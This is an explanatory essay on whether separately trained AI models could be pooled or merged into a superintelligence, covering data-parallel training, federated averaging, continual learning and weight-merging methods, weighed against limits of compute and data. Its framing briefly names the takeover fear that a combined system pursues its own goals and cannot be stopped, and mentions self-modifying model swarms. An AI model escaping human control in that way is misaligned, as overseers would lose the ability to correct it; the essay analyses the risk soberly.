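# Could many trained AI models merge into a superintelligence? The scenario, and the limits of cost, compute and data

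## The scenario and the argument against it

Most accounts of how artificial intelligence could exceed human ability describe one system that grows larger or improves itself, but another account starts from many systems. Companies, universities and hobbyists have trained many AI models on different material, and those models are good at different things. If somebody found a way to combine them, the result might have more knowledge and ability than any single model, and possibly more than any group of people. Some writers on AI risk treat this as a route to superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual domains. The usual reply is that advanced models cost too much to train, and that the world is running short of data to train them on.

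### Models, training and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* calls them "numerical knobs" for the strength of the connections inside the network. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than an English word. Pre-training comes first, on a huge and very mixed body of text, and produces a base model that can handle almost any subject passably. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. For example, a base model fine-tuned on enough clinical notes and medical exam questions becomes a medical expert. Whatever a model learns in either stage is stored in its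 weights.

Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By a common approximation, training takes six FLOP per weight per token. Chinchilla, which the Google laboratory DeepMind described in 2022, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

A scaling law relates a model's performance to three inputs: the number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of compute. Researchers usually measure performance by loss, which Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains as how far a model's predictions are from reality. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as the inputs grow, but with diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same proportion of the loss that training can still remove, so each step takes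 ten times as much compute as the one before and gains a bit less. The inputs also have to grow together. The journalist Timothy B. Lee's late 2023 essay in Understanding AI, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, recounts how DeepMind's Chinchilla beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had more than twice as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. DeepMind concluded that a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double the data, which takes four times the compute. Both halves of the argument against combining models are based on this arithmetic.

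### Three forms of superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do things other animals cannot.

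People who expect superintelligence from combined models mostly appeal to the collective form. It does best on work that members can split up and do in parallel, but this adds communication overhead. The guide's author suspects that a sufficiently fast single mind could match a collective at anything. The author considers a possible counterexample, that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but discounts it because one fast system could also try varied approaches at different times. The scenario depends heavily on that counterexample, since the point of combining *different* models is that each has something the others lack. Bostrom also thought that any of the three forms could eventually produce the other two, so a collective might lead to another form.

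Whether a collective of models would count as a superintelligence depends on the definition. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. To meet that definition, a collective of models would have to outperform a big company or a research field, which are themselves collectives. They list large multi-agent collectives as one of four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence. The other three are larger scale, new kinds of AI and AI that improves itself, and they expect that several of the four could happen at once.

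### The scenario

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, by the pseudonymous writer devrandom (2024), gives a fairly concrete early version of the scenario. Meta trained a 70-billion-weight version of its Llama 3 model on a cluster of about 24,000 graphics processors. Each chip can produce around 2,000 tokens a second running the finished model. If a working copy needs 40 tokens a second, each chip can run 50 copies and the whole cluster can run 1.2 million. If the same ratio holds for the first model with human-level ability, whoever trains it could immediately run about a million copies. devrandom expects that these copies could act together as a collective superintelligence, even though one alone would present minimal risk.

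That version involves identical copies, and commenters objected that these might share the same blind spots, while human groups seem to gain a lot from diversity. Other versions start with models that differ from one another. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues for groups of diverse AI agents over a single all-knowing one, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork" general intelligence whose members are not generally intelligent on their own. *Emergence of superintelligence from AI hiveminds* describes a looser swarm of reasoning models that use one another roughly as people now use chatbots and modify themselves as they go.

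In this scenario, many models exist, each with knowledge or skill that the others lack. Somebody combines them, or they combine themselves. The combination outperforms people and human organisations in nearly every intellectual field, without anybody having to train one gigantic model. The dangers are then the ones people fear from any superintelligence, above all that it pursues its own goals and nobody can stop it.

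### Four meanings of "combine"

Everything in that paragraph depends on what "combine" means, and people use the word for at least four different operations. Suppose there are three models, one for medicine, one for law and one for computer code. An insulin pump has harmed a patient by giving the wrong dose, and the family wants to know what happened and whether they can sue.

**Copies that pool their updates.** Here the three must start as copies of one model. One copy works in a hospital, one in a law firm and one in a software company, and each turns its experience into small changes to its weights. A central server averages the changes and sends the result back to every copy. After enough rounds, any copy can handle the whole insulin-pump case, because each has what all three learned. Geoffrey Hinton, Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever have all described versions of this. One reply to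 devrandom describes a variant that sends less data. The copies send only their novel or difficult cases, a few kilobytes of text at a time, to a central machine that keeps training and sending out new weights.

**Weight merging.** Now suppose the three are separate experts that different people have already trained. An engineer averages the first weight of all three, then the second, and so on through all the billions. (Real methods are more sophisticated than a plain average.) Palazzolo, in *Why Two Models Are Better Than One*, describes the hoped-for result as one model with the strengths of the originals and no additional training. It would be the same size as any one of the three, and it would handle the pump case alone. Plain averaging only works if the models have the same shape, because otherwise their weights don't match up one to one.

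In **distillation**, an engineer puts many questions to the medical, legal and coding models, records their answers, and trains a fourth model, the student, to give the same ones. The three teacher models can be built differently from each other and from the student, because the student learns only from their answers. Once trained, the student handles the pump case, and the engineer can switch the teachers off. This requires a training run for the student, plus the work of producing the answers.

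**Models that work together unmerged.** Models can also work together without any change to their weights. The medical model reads the patient's records and finds that the dose was too high, the coding model searches the pump's software for the fault, and the legal model drafts the claim and queries the medical model about prognosis. The SinapisAI Team's *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar commercial system. It keeps a profile of each model's strengths and chooses which to call next based on the results so far and the money and time left. The company's premise is close to the scenario's. It describes an expanding "model universe" of independently built models whose strengths go to waste unless something coordinates them. In an ensemble, which is a simpler arrangement, several models answer the same question and a vote or a judge decides between them.

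Pooling, merging and distillation all produce a single set of weights, which anyone who has the file can copy. Models that stay separate are more like a firm, with knowledge spread among the members and text passing between them.

Mixing these up causes confusion. A commenter under devrandom's post objected that a million separately fine-tuned models would not merge into one model of the same size that is good at all million tasks, because fine-tuning on one task tends to damage performance on others. This happens partly because capacity is limited. A model with 7 billion 32-bit weights can hold at most 28 gigabytes of information, and if it is full, it has to lose something to store anything new. Another commenter answered that updates obviously do combine, since every large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips and shares the changes. The first replied, "I think we may be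 using words differently", which seems right. The first commenter was thinking of finished specialists in unrelated fields, such as gene sequences and program code, while the second was thinking of copies that stay synchronized as they learn.

### The rebuttal, premise by premise

The reply from cost and data can be set out as follows:

1. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, are so costly to train, and the cost is rising so fast, that only a few will ever exist.
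2. Combining them into something better takes compute on a scale similar to training them.
3. Training data is running out, so neither the separate models nor the combination can improve much.
4. Superintelligence by way of combined models is therefore implausible.

Rejecting one premise doesn't require rejecting the others. Someone could expect training to become cheap and still think the data will run out, or doubt that anybody would pay to combine the models even if they think data is plentiful.

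This exact argument is an assembly. Its parts appear in print mostly as objections to superintelligence in general, or to an "intelligence explosion" in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Academic treatments are thin as well. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt as numbered premises the three arguments that they judged most popular, and neither cost nor data is among them. (The three are that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that human frailty is the real problem, and that people will have chances to step in.)

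Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) probably comes closest to connecting the scenario with the argument against it. The essay responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had forecast superintelligence within the decade. Its author thinks he underestimates "the two major limiting factors: energy and data". By Aschenbrenner's own figures, the leading systems would need 10 gigawatts by 2028, the output of about ten typical power plants, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars, and 100 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost of a trillion. The author agrees with him that AI will outsmart humans before long, but objects to his forecast of an intelligence explosion afterwards. The essay doesn't discuss combining models.

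El Louadi (2025) gives the fullest version of the cost argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. By his figures, yearly research spending grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He argues that if AI were starting to improve itself, each gain should be getting cheaper. MMLU is an awkward measure of this, because nobody can score above 100 per cent and gains have to shrink as models get near the top. He adds that scaling laws have held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sudden jump, and that four firms control 90 per cent of compute. That last figure is the nearest he gets to saying that few frontier models will exist. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* argues similarly, using an invented example in which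 a machine of 200 "intelligence points" runs on one kilowatt and a few more points might take ten times the power. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, also argues from "the physical reality of computation".

Fewer people have argued in writing that combining models would itself take substantial resources. The argument appears in the discussion under *It does not require superintelligence to share representations between different neural networks*, where one participant doubts that two networks could easily share facts that were in only one network's training data. Another guesses that the "glue" to turn an English-only model and a Japanese-only model into a translator would take less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train them.

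Data is the most commonly cited of the three limits. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls it "a key objection people raise" and divides it into three problems: there may be too little data of a kind that developers already have (quantity), the data may be too poor to teach a higher level of skill (quality), or it may leave out whole areas of knowledge (coverage). The paper argues that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. The Nautilus essay's concern about data is mainly coverage. It argues that models have already absorbed much of what is online but lack the tacit knowledge in people's heads, so however good the algorithms get, "a computer can't learn from what isn't there".

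Lee started with the quantity of data, citing an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that growing models would reach the limit of high-quality text around 2026. He allowed that better learning methods might make the shortage illusory. His deeper objection is about knowledge. A physics student who has reached the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks will not become superhuman by reading 200, because the other 180 mostly repeat what she knows. And knowledge of French literature is no help in designing a rocket, so he expected rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets and chip companies the best AI for chips, with no single AI better than humans at everything. Lee meant this as a reason for calm, but it is also a good description of the models that the scenario proposes to combine, a step his essay doesn't discuss.

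## Copies of one model that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton has probably done the most to spread the idea that AI models could overtake people by pooling what they learn. Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, began making the argument in public around the time he left Google in 2023. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reported Hinton's view that AI systems can copy their knowledge to each other almost instantly.

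### Hinton's argument

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton argues that digital models can share knowledge in a way people can't. A person's knowledge is in the strengths of the connections between their neurons, and those strengths would be useless in anyone else's brain. People therefore have to teach each other with words and examples, which is slow. A digital model's weights work on many different machines, so Hinton concludes that thousands of identical agents can study thousands of different datasets and share the results "by averaging their weight changes". He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

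Hinton made the argument again in June 2026, in an interview on the Big Technology Podcast. Kantrowitz's (2026) article about the interview, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, focuses mainly on his claim that chatbots are conscious. In the excerpt in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he explains that each copy calculates how its weights should change to absorb the data it saw. All the copies then change their weights "by the average of what everybody wants". He says that if the model has a trillion weights, the copies exchange something like a trillion bits.

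People exchange far less. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) summarises a lecture in Hobart, Australia, in which Hinton put a sentence at roughly 100 bits and a weight exchange between two digital agents at a billion bits, ten million times as much. The trillion-bit figure from the June interview would make the ratio ten billion. In a clip played on a University of Manitoba (2026) podcast, he says more loosely that language models are "millions of times better than us" at sharing what they have learned.

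These ratios compare the sizes of the messages, not how much information the other copies gain from them. Suppose a copy trains on a million tokens, about ten novels. If the model's vocabulary has 130,000 tokens, specifying each one takes 17 bits, so the novels come to about 17 million bits. The copy's new weights depend only on its old weights, the training procedure and the novels. The other copies already have the first two, so the update can't give them more information than the novels would, even if it takes a trillion bits to write down. The copy could send the novels instead and let the others train on them.

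When one copy sends its weight changes to the others, they get the effect of studying the text without doing the computation, whereas a human student has to read every book. This is still a very large advantage, but the bit counts aren't a good measure of it.

### How the averaging works

Engineers call the basic method data-parallel training. It has four steps, which the machines repeat many thousands of times:

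1. Every copy starts with the same weights.
2. Each copy reads a different batch of text and computes a gradient. This is a list with one number for each weight, giving how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.
3. The machines exchange their gradients and take the mean.
4. Every copy makes the same update, so they all have identical weights again.

The simplest update rule is:

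new weights = old weights − step size × mean gradient

The minus sign is there because the gradient points towards higher loss, and training should go the other way. (Real training runs use more elaborate rules that also keep track of earlier gradients.)

For example, suppose a model has two weights, 1.0 and 3.0, and is trained with a step size of 0.1. Copy A processes medical notes and computes the gradient (−4, 0). Copy B processes court judgments and computes (0, 2). The mean is (−2, 1), so both copies change their weights to 1.0 − 0.1 × (−2) = 1.2 and 3.0 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.9. Copy A's second weight has changed because of court judgments that only copy B processed. A real model doesn't have separate weights for medicine and law, and most batches affect most weights, but the arithmetic is the same.

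Averaging has moved each weight only half as far as one copy training alone would have moved it. A would have moved the first weight to 1.4, and B would have moved the second to 2.8. Engineers usually take larger steps when they use more copies, which compensates for this up to a point.

Copies can also produce conflicting updates, as happens constantly in ordinary training, when one server's data favours lowering a weight and another's favours raising it. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a Korean critique of Hinton, raises this case. Averaging the gradients resolves the conflict. If the two gradients for a weight are −4 and 2, the mean is −1 and the weight rises slightly, which lowers the loss on the two batches combined. The critique also correctly points out that copies on different hardware often don't compute exactly the same thing,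 because of small differences in rounding and software. But gradients are already noisy estimates from small samples of text, and training tolerates much larger errors than these.

If the batches are the same size, the mean of their gradients is the gradient of one big batch containing all the text. So a thousand copies that exchange gradients at every step end up with the same model as one machine that processes all the text in batches a thousand times as large, but they finish much sooner. The speed matters because models train on so much text. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day for 80 years would read about 3.5 billion words. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is about 300 times as much text.

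Developers already train individual models this way. For Gemini 1.0, in 2023, Google spread copies across more than one data centre and combined their updates. Hinton's argument therefore explains well how existing models acquired so much knowledge, but the method he describes combines copies of one model, not separately trained models. A gradient is calculated for one particular set of weights. If a hospital and a law firm have trained two unrelated models, the first model's gradients are no use to the second, and combining the models takes a different method, such as merging their weights or distillation.

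### When copies drift apart

Exchanging gradients at every step requires very fast connections. With a trillion weights at 16 bits each, one exchange is two terabytes. Sending that over a gigabit-per-second connection, which is fast for a home or office, would take more than four hours. By comparison, a training step in a large cluster usually takes seconds. Copies in different buildings or countries therefore have to train separately between exchanges, while their weights drift apart.

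Drift can make the average worse. Suppose a hospital copy does best when a certain weight is 0 and a law-firm copy does best when it is 10, but moving the weight a given distance from its optimum raises the law-firm copy's loss nine times as much. Their losses are ½w² and ½ × 9(w − 10)². If they exchange gradients at every step, the weight settles at 9, where their combined loss is 45. If each trains alone to its own optimum before they average, the weight ends up at 5, where the combined loss is 125. The final average counts both copies equally, even though the law-firm copy's loss is more sensitive to the weight.

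In practice, copies can train alone for a long time before this becomes a serious problem. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2017) introduced a method called federated averaging. A server sends the current weights to a selection of phones. Each phone trains on its own data, often going through it several times, and returns its new weights. The server averages them, giving more influence to phones with more data, and starts another round. The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than exchanging gradients at every step, and users' data stayed on their phones. Google has since used it to improve next-word suggestions in its phone keyboard, so copies of a small model have already pooled what they learned from millions of people's typing.

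Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) adapted the idea to language models in *DiLoCo* ("distributed low-communication training"). Each copy trains alone for about 500 steps. The system then averages the changes in the copies' weights and uses that average as a gradient for one larger step, with some momentum carried over from previous rounds. In tests with eight copies of models with up to 400 million weights, DiLoCo performed as well as training that exchanged gradients at every step, with 500 times less communication. Nearly all of that traffic was unnecessary there, which is another reason not to take Hinton's bit counts literally.

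Two later runs used methods derived from this one to train models over the ordinary internet. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens in late 2024. The run used up to 14 machines at a time on three continents. They exchanged compressed updates every 100 steps, which cut communication by a factor of about 400. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026, with 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion training tokens. Its developers let anyone with suitable hardware join or leave during training, and called the run the largest of its kind so far.

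Training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP for INTELLECT-1 and 5 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B, using the approximation of six FLOP per weight per token. Covenant-72B took slightly less compute than Chinchilla, a model from 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B.

These runs show that people without a giant data centre can train a fairly large model together. DiLoCo reduces communication between machines, but someone still has to supply all the computation, so the runs don't show that this kind of training is cheap. It also took more than home computers, since each of INTELLECT-1's machines had eight H100s, which are expensive data-centre chips.

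### Copies that learn on the job

Apart from Google's phone keyboard, the examples so far involve copies that learn before release, from text collected for them. In the version closer to the catastrophe scenario, copies learn after release, from the work they do. This version comes from a late 2025 podcast in which Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

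Sutskever's part of it is about how one mind learns. He pointed out that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning continually, so the first superintelligence might not know how to do every job either. He compared it to a "superintelligent 15-year-old" eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Releasing it would start a period of trial and error.

Patel added the idea of pooling in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, though people sometimes credit Sutskever with the whole scenario. Copies of the model would work throughout the economy and learn every job at once. By "amalgamating their learnings", they would give one model the skills of the whole workforce. Patel argued that this model would in effect be superintelligent "even without any sort of recursive self-improvement in software", and asked whether Sutskever expected an intelligence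 explosion from broad deployment. Sutskever replied that very rapid economic growth was possible, but didn't say whether he thought merging would work.

In Patel's version, the model wouldn't have to improve its own algorithm once it was deployed, but it would need a very good one to begin with, able to learn a job about as well as a person does. Sutskever thinks such a learner is 5 to 20 years away, so the scenario still depends on a breakthrough.

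Patel argues that the breakthrough is possible because humans can learn this well and computers can merge copies. He says, "You just need both of those combined." I don't think combining them is as easy as it sounds. Averaging works best when copies make small changes from a shared starting point. A copy that learned like a person might change a lot after a single bad week at work, and a million copies with different experiences could drift apart quickly. The two abilities may well be compatible, but the fact that each exists separately doesn't show that they are.

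In an earlier essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines a Google run by "mega-Sundar", an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn from customers, engineers and markets. He expects this to be more efficient than plain averaging. The copies might write summaries, pass on their internal representations directly, or make precise edits to the weights to store a particular insight. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and he doesn't cite a working example of the whole process.

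Two points in the essay also count against the scenario. In a footnote, Patel suggests that AIs might do better to keep communicating in discrete symbols, because compressing what they know forces them to work out what is important. If so, the narrow channel that Hinton treats as a human handicap is partly useful. Patel also expects that once labour is easy to copy, a firm's main protection from competitors will be its private knowledge and data. A carmaker then wouldn't want its AI workers' experience to end up in a model that its rivals can hire, so pooling within one company looks much easier to arrange than pooling across the whole economy.

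### Whether deployed models can keep learning

Most deployed language models don't update their weights from the work they do. In a University of Toronto (2025) release, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel says that models' parameters "get updated every six months" and that models don't learn during a conversation as people do. OhmyNews makes this its main objection to Hinton. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is usually rereading stored notes from earlier conversations. This leaves its weights unchanged, so the copies have no weight changes to average.

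The objection holds for most current products, but not in principle. Some companies train later models on conversations with earlier ones, which is a slow kind of pooling. OhmyNews adds that serving users takes a lot of computation before any learning starts. A running model uses about two FLOP per weight for each token, and learning from that token takes roughly four more, so a copy that learned from everything it read would need about three times the compute, a large increase but not a prohibitive one.

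Forgetting is a harder problem. Training a model on new material changes weights that also store old knowledge, and nothing in the new material corrects the damage. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured this by teaching a model new facts and then testing it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, and by 71 per cent with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The researchers then gave the model a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots that the new facts used unusually heavily. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its general-knowledge score fell by only 11 per cent.

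Other researchers have reduced forgetting by changing what the model trains on. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and learns to favour the ones that score well. For the same gain on a new task, reinforcement learning damaged old abilities less, apparently because it favours solutions close to what the model already does. A follow-up from January 2026, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, applied a similar idea to learning from demonstrations. The model answers with a demonstration in view, then learns to give similar answers without it. One model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

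Cursor, which makes a code editor, offers a commercial example of learning from deployment. It reported in September 2025 that it was retraining its autocomplete model several times a day on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. The updated model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often. Many running copies thus improve one model, although they send their experience to a central trainer and don't average their weights. Autocomplete suits this method unusually well because Cursor handles hundreds of millions of requests a day and learns immediately whether each suggestion was accepted, whereas a lawyer may wait years to find out whether a piece of advice was good.

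Rich Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, doubts that these improvements will be enough. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that he calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and has started a company to build agents that learn while they operate. His opinion deserves some weight, but it is a judgment about which research direction is promising and doesn't show that the existing methods will fail.

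Pooling might reduce forgetting. A model that spends a month on law and then a month on medicine forgets law because the second month includes no legal text. If copies work in both fields at once and exchange updates often, every update includes both. The skills at risk are then those no copy currently uses, which developers can protect by mixing in some old training material. But published tests of continual learning mostly involve a few skills or a limited set of facts, while in Patel's scenario copies spend months or years learning every job in the economy.

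## Averaging the weights of separately trained models

Copies of one model can pool what they learn because their weights start out identical and stay similar. The catastrophe scenario usually involves combining models that different people trained on different material, which is harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson were already debating online in 2008 whether AIs could exchange knowledge like this.

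### The 2008 dispute

Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself until it far surpassed all others, while Hanson expected progress to be spread across many systems. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky summarised Hanson's view as he understood it. A large and varied population of AIs, each competent in its own field, would trade knowledge and skills until their whole economy took off together. No single AI would be better than any human, but collectively they might be. This is close to the scenario of combined models.

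Yudkowsky doubted that such specialists would exist. He thought a system with human-level skill at biology research would need most of the machinery of a general mind, so a world of one-job AIs would be like a global economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. He also thought AIs would struggle to trade what they had learned. If two AIs with the same code each saw an apple for the first time, they would form separate concepts of it and build further ideas on those concepts, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Different architectures would make this much worse. He thought it would usually be easier to share the raw data and let each system learn for itself, but he made an exception for similar agents designed to trade within their own family of code.

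Hanson thought the variety of architectures was a sign that the field was young. New technologies tend to appear in many designs (there were once steam-powered cars) before most producers settle on one. He expected most AI developers to settle on one too, and sharing to get easier as they did.

In 2023, a review of the debate on the forum LessWrong judged that Hanson was right on this point. Its author argued that AI had standardised on neural networks, mostly transformers. People were also merging fine-tuned versions of image generators by averaging their weights. Several commenters disagreed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, believed that averaging only worked for image generators, and that language models could learn from each other only by training on each other's outputs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also sided with Yudkowsky, because developers mostly retrain their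 systems and reuse very little. Another commenter pointed to papers in which averaging had worked for language models, as long as the models shared their initial weights and the early part of their training. Habryka replied that this condition would rule out sharing between the vast majority of large language models, and the commenter agreed.

Architectures have standardised, as Hanson predicted, but two transformers with identical layouts still usually can't be averaged if they started training from different random weights.

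### Why a plain average fails

A small network that computes |x|, the absolute value of x, shows the problem. Inputs of 3 and −3 both give 3. The network has two hidden units, which are intermediate steps between input and output. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network then multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight and adds the two products.

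Let the incoming weights be (1, −1) and the outgoing weights (1, 1). For x = 3, the first unit passes on 3 and the second passes on 0. For x = −3, the first passes on 0 and the second passes on 3. The output is 3 both times.

Swapping the two units changes the incoming weights to (−1, 1) and leaves the outgoing weights at (1, 1), and the network still computes exactly the same function. But the average of the original and swapped networks has incoming weights (0, 0), so it outputs zero for every x.

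At a fraction λ of the distance from one network to the other, the output is |1 − 2λ| times the right answer, so a quarter of the way along it is half what it should be. Researchers call this kind of rise in error a loss barrier, and measure it as the highest loss on the straight line between two sets of weights, minus the average loss at the two ends. They often picture the two models as lying in separate valleys, or basins, with a ridge between them.

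When two networks are each trained from random starting weights, nothing puts their units in the same order, and there are many possible orders. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) calculates that a simple network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ arrangements that all compute the same function, compared with around 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

### Lining up the units first

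The obvious fix is to reorder one model's units to match the other's before averaging. In the example, if we swap the second network's units back, the average computes |x| correctly.

Ainsworth and colleagues tested three ways to find the right order of units. The first runs the same data through both models and pairs units that respond similarly. The second pairs units with similar weights, which needs no data. The third uses a training loop to search for the order that gives the best averaged model. It worked best but took far more computation.

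Matching by weights can't treat each layer separately, because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next. Finding the best order for all the layers together is computationally intractable in general. The researchers instead fix every layer except one, find the best order for that one (a standard problem with fast solutions), and cycle through the layers until the orders stop changing. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

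"Git Re-Basin" aligned two image classifiers trained independently on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and averaged their weights with no loss barrier. On ImageNet, which is much larger and harder, alignment lowered the barrier but didn't remove it. The paper also merged models trained on separate datasets, which is closer to what the scenario needs. The merged model had a lower test loss than either original, but it wasn't more accurate.

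Merging more than two models adds another difficulty. The original method takes each model in turn and aligns it with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the average of unaligned models is usually a broken model, and therefore a poor target. The paper proposes merging in pairs, so that eight models become four, then two, then one, although this takes more computation.

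Language models are harder to align because a transformer's internal representations can be rotated, as well as reordered, without changing what it computes. A feature held by one unit in the first model can then be spread across hundreds in the second. Theus and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allowed for rotations and several other such changes. They found paths with little or no loss barrier between independently trained GPT-2-type models, and extended the method to models of different widths. This is real progress on the problem Habryka raised, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. In their March 2026 survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng still call a shared pre-trained starting point the most important factor in whether models can be merged.

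Better alignment might eventually solve the ordering problem, but it can't pair up knowledge that only one model has. Suppose a medical model has a group of units for drug interactions and a legal model has nothing similar. The alignment method still has to match those units with something, perhaps a group that handles contract clauses, and averaging then weakens both. Song and Zheng cite research showing that models which rely on fundamentally different features can't be joined by a straight path. This is a serious problem for the scenario, since the reason to combine the models is that they have learned different things.

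### Why models from one base can be merged

Models fine-tuned from the same base model avoid most of this problem. If a medical model and a legal model share a base, their units begin in the same order, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to disturb that order. A unit that responded to dates in the base model will probably still respond to dates in both fine-tuned models.

The survey gives a formula for why it helps that the experts stay close together. For two models tested on the same task,

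loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (C / 8) × (distance between the models)²

where C is a limit on how sharply the loss can curve. If the distance halves, the worst possible damage falls to a quarter. The formula only gives an upper limit, so models that are far apart might still average well, but models that are close together have to.

The simplest way to use this is task arithmetic. For each expert, subtract the base model's weights from the expert's weights. The result is called a task vector, and it lists everything fine-tuning changed. Then add the task vectors together, scale the sum and add it to the base:

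merged = base + λ × [(expert 1 − base) + (expert 2 − base) + …]

With N experts and λ = 1/N, this is the average of the experts' weights. A larger λ keeps more of what each expert learned, but also more of the conflict between them.

Experts conflict when they need to move the same weight in different directions. Suppose the medical expert raised a weight by 0.6, the legal expert lowered it by 0.2 and the coding expert raised it by 0.01. The average change is about 0.14, so the medical expert loses most of a change it may have needed, and the legal expert gets the opposite of what it wanted. A method called TIES deals with this in three steps:

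1. It sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, because they are probably noise. Here the coding expert's 0.01 goes.
2. It picks a direction for each weight by comparing the total upward change with the total downward change. Here 0.6 beats 0.2, so the weight will go up.
3. It averages only the changes that agree with that direction, which gives 0.6. (It then scales the result by λ, as before.)

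TIES keeps the medical expert's change intact and discards the legal expert's. This prevents the two changes from cancelling each other out, but TIES can't preserve both when they move the same weight in opposite directions.

DARE reduces conflict by deleting changes at random. If it keeps one change in five, it multiplies the remaining changes by five, so a change of 0.02 becomes 0.1 a fifth of the time and zero otherwise, which still averages 0.02. Two experts that both changed a given weight will both keep their changes only 4 per cent of the time, so their changes conflict much less often. Deleting 80 per cent of the changes is less harmful than it sounds because fine-tuning tends to spread what a model learns over far more weights than necessary.

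### How much merging gains

Yadav, Vu and colleagues ran the first large test of these methods in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024). They used four sizes of Google's PaLM-2, from 1 billion to 64 billion weights, each as a base model and as a version trained to follow instructions. From each model they made eight experts in tasks such as summarisation, sentiment analysis and answering questions about a passage. They then merged two, four, six or eight experts at a time, using four methods, for a total of 384 merges.

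Merging worked much better when the experts were trained from the instruction-trained version of the base model than from the plain one. On a scale where 1 means as good as the specialist at its own task, merges of 8-billion-weight experts from the plain base scored 0.66 with two experts and 0.39 with eight. With experts from the instruction-trained version, the scores were 0.91 with two and 0.86 with eight. Larger models also merged better, and at the largest size the merging method hardly mattered.

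On kinds of task that none of the experts had trained on, merges of more than six large instruction-trained experts did better than a single model trained on all eight types of task together. This is the most encouraging result for the scenario, because it shows that combining experts can produce some general ability that ordinary training on the same material doesn't. But merged models often did worse than the individual experts on the tasks those experts had trained on. Those tasks are also mostly different ways of using language, which the base model could already do to some extent, so merging the experts didn't combine separate bodies of knowledge such as medicine and law.

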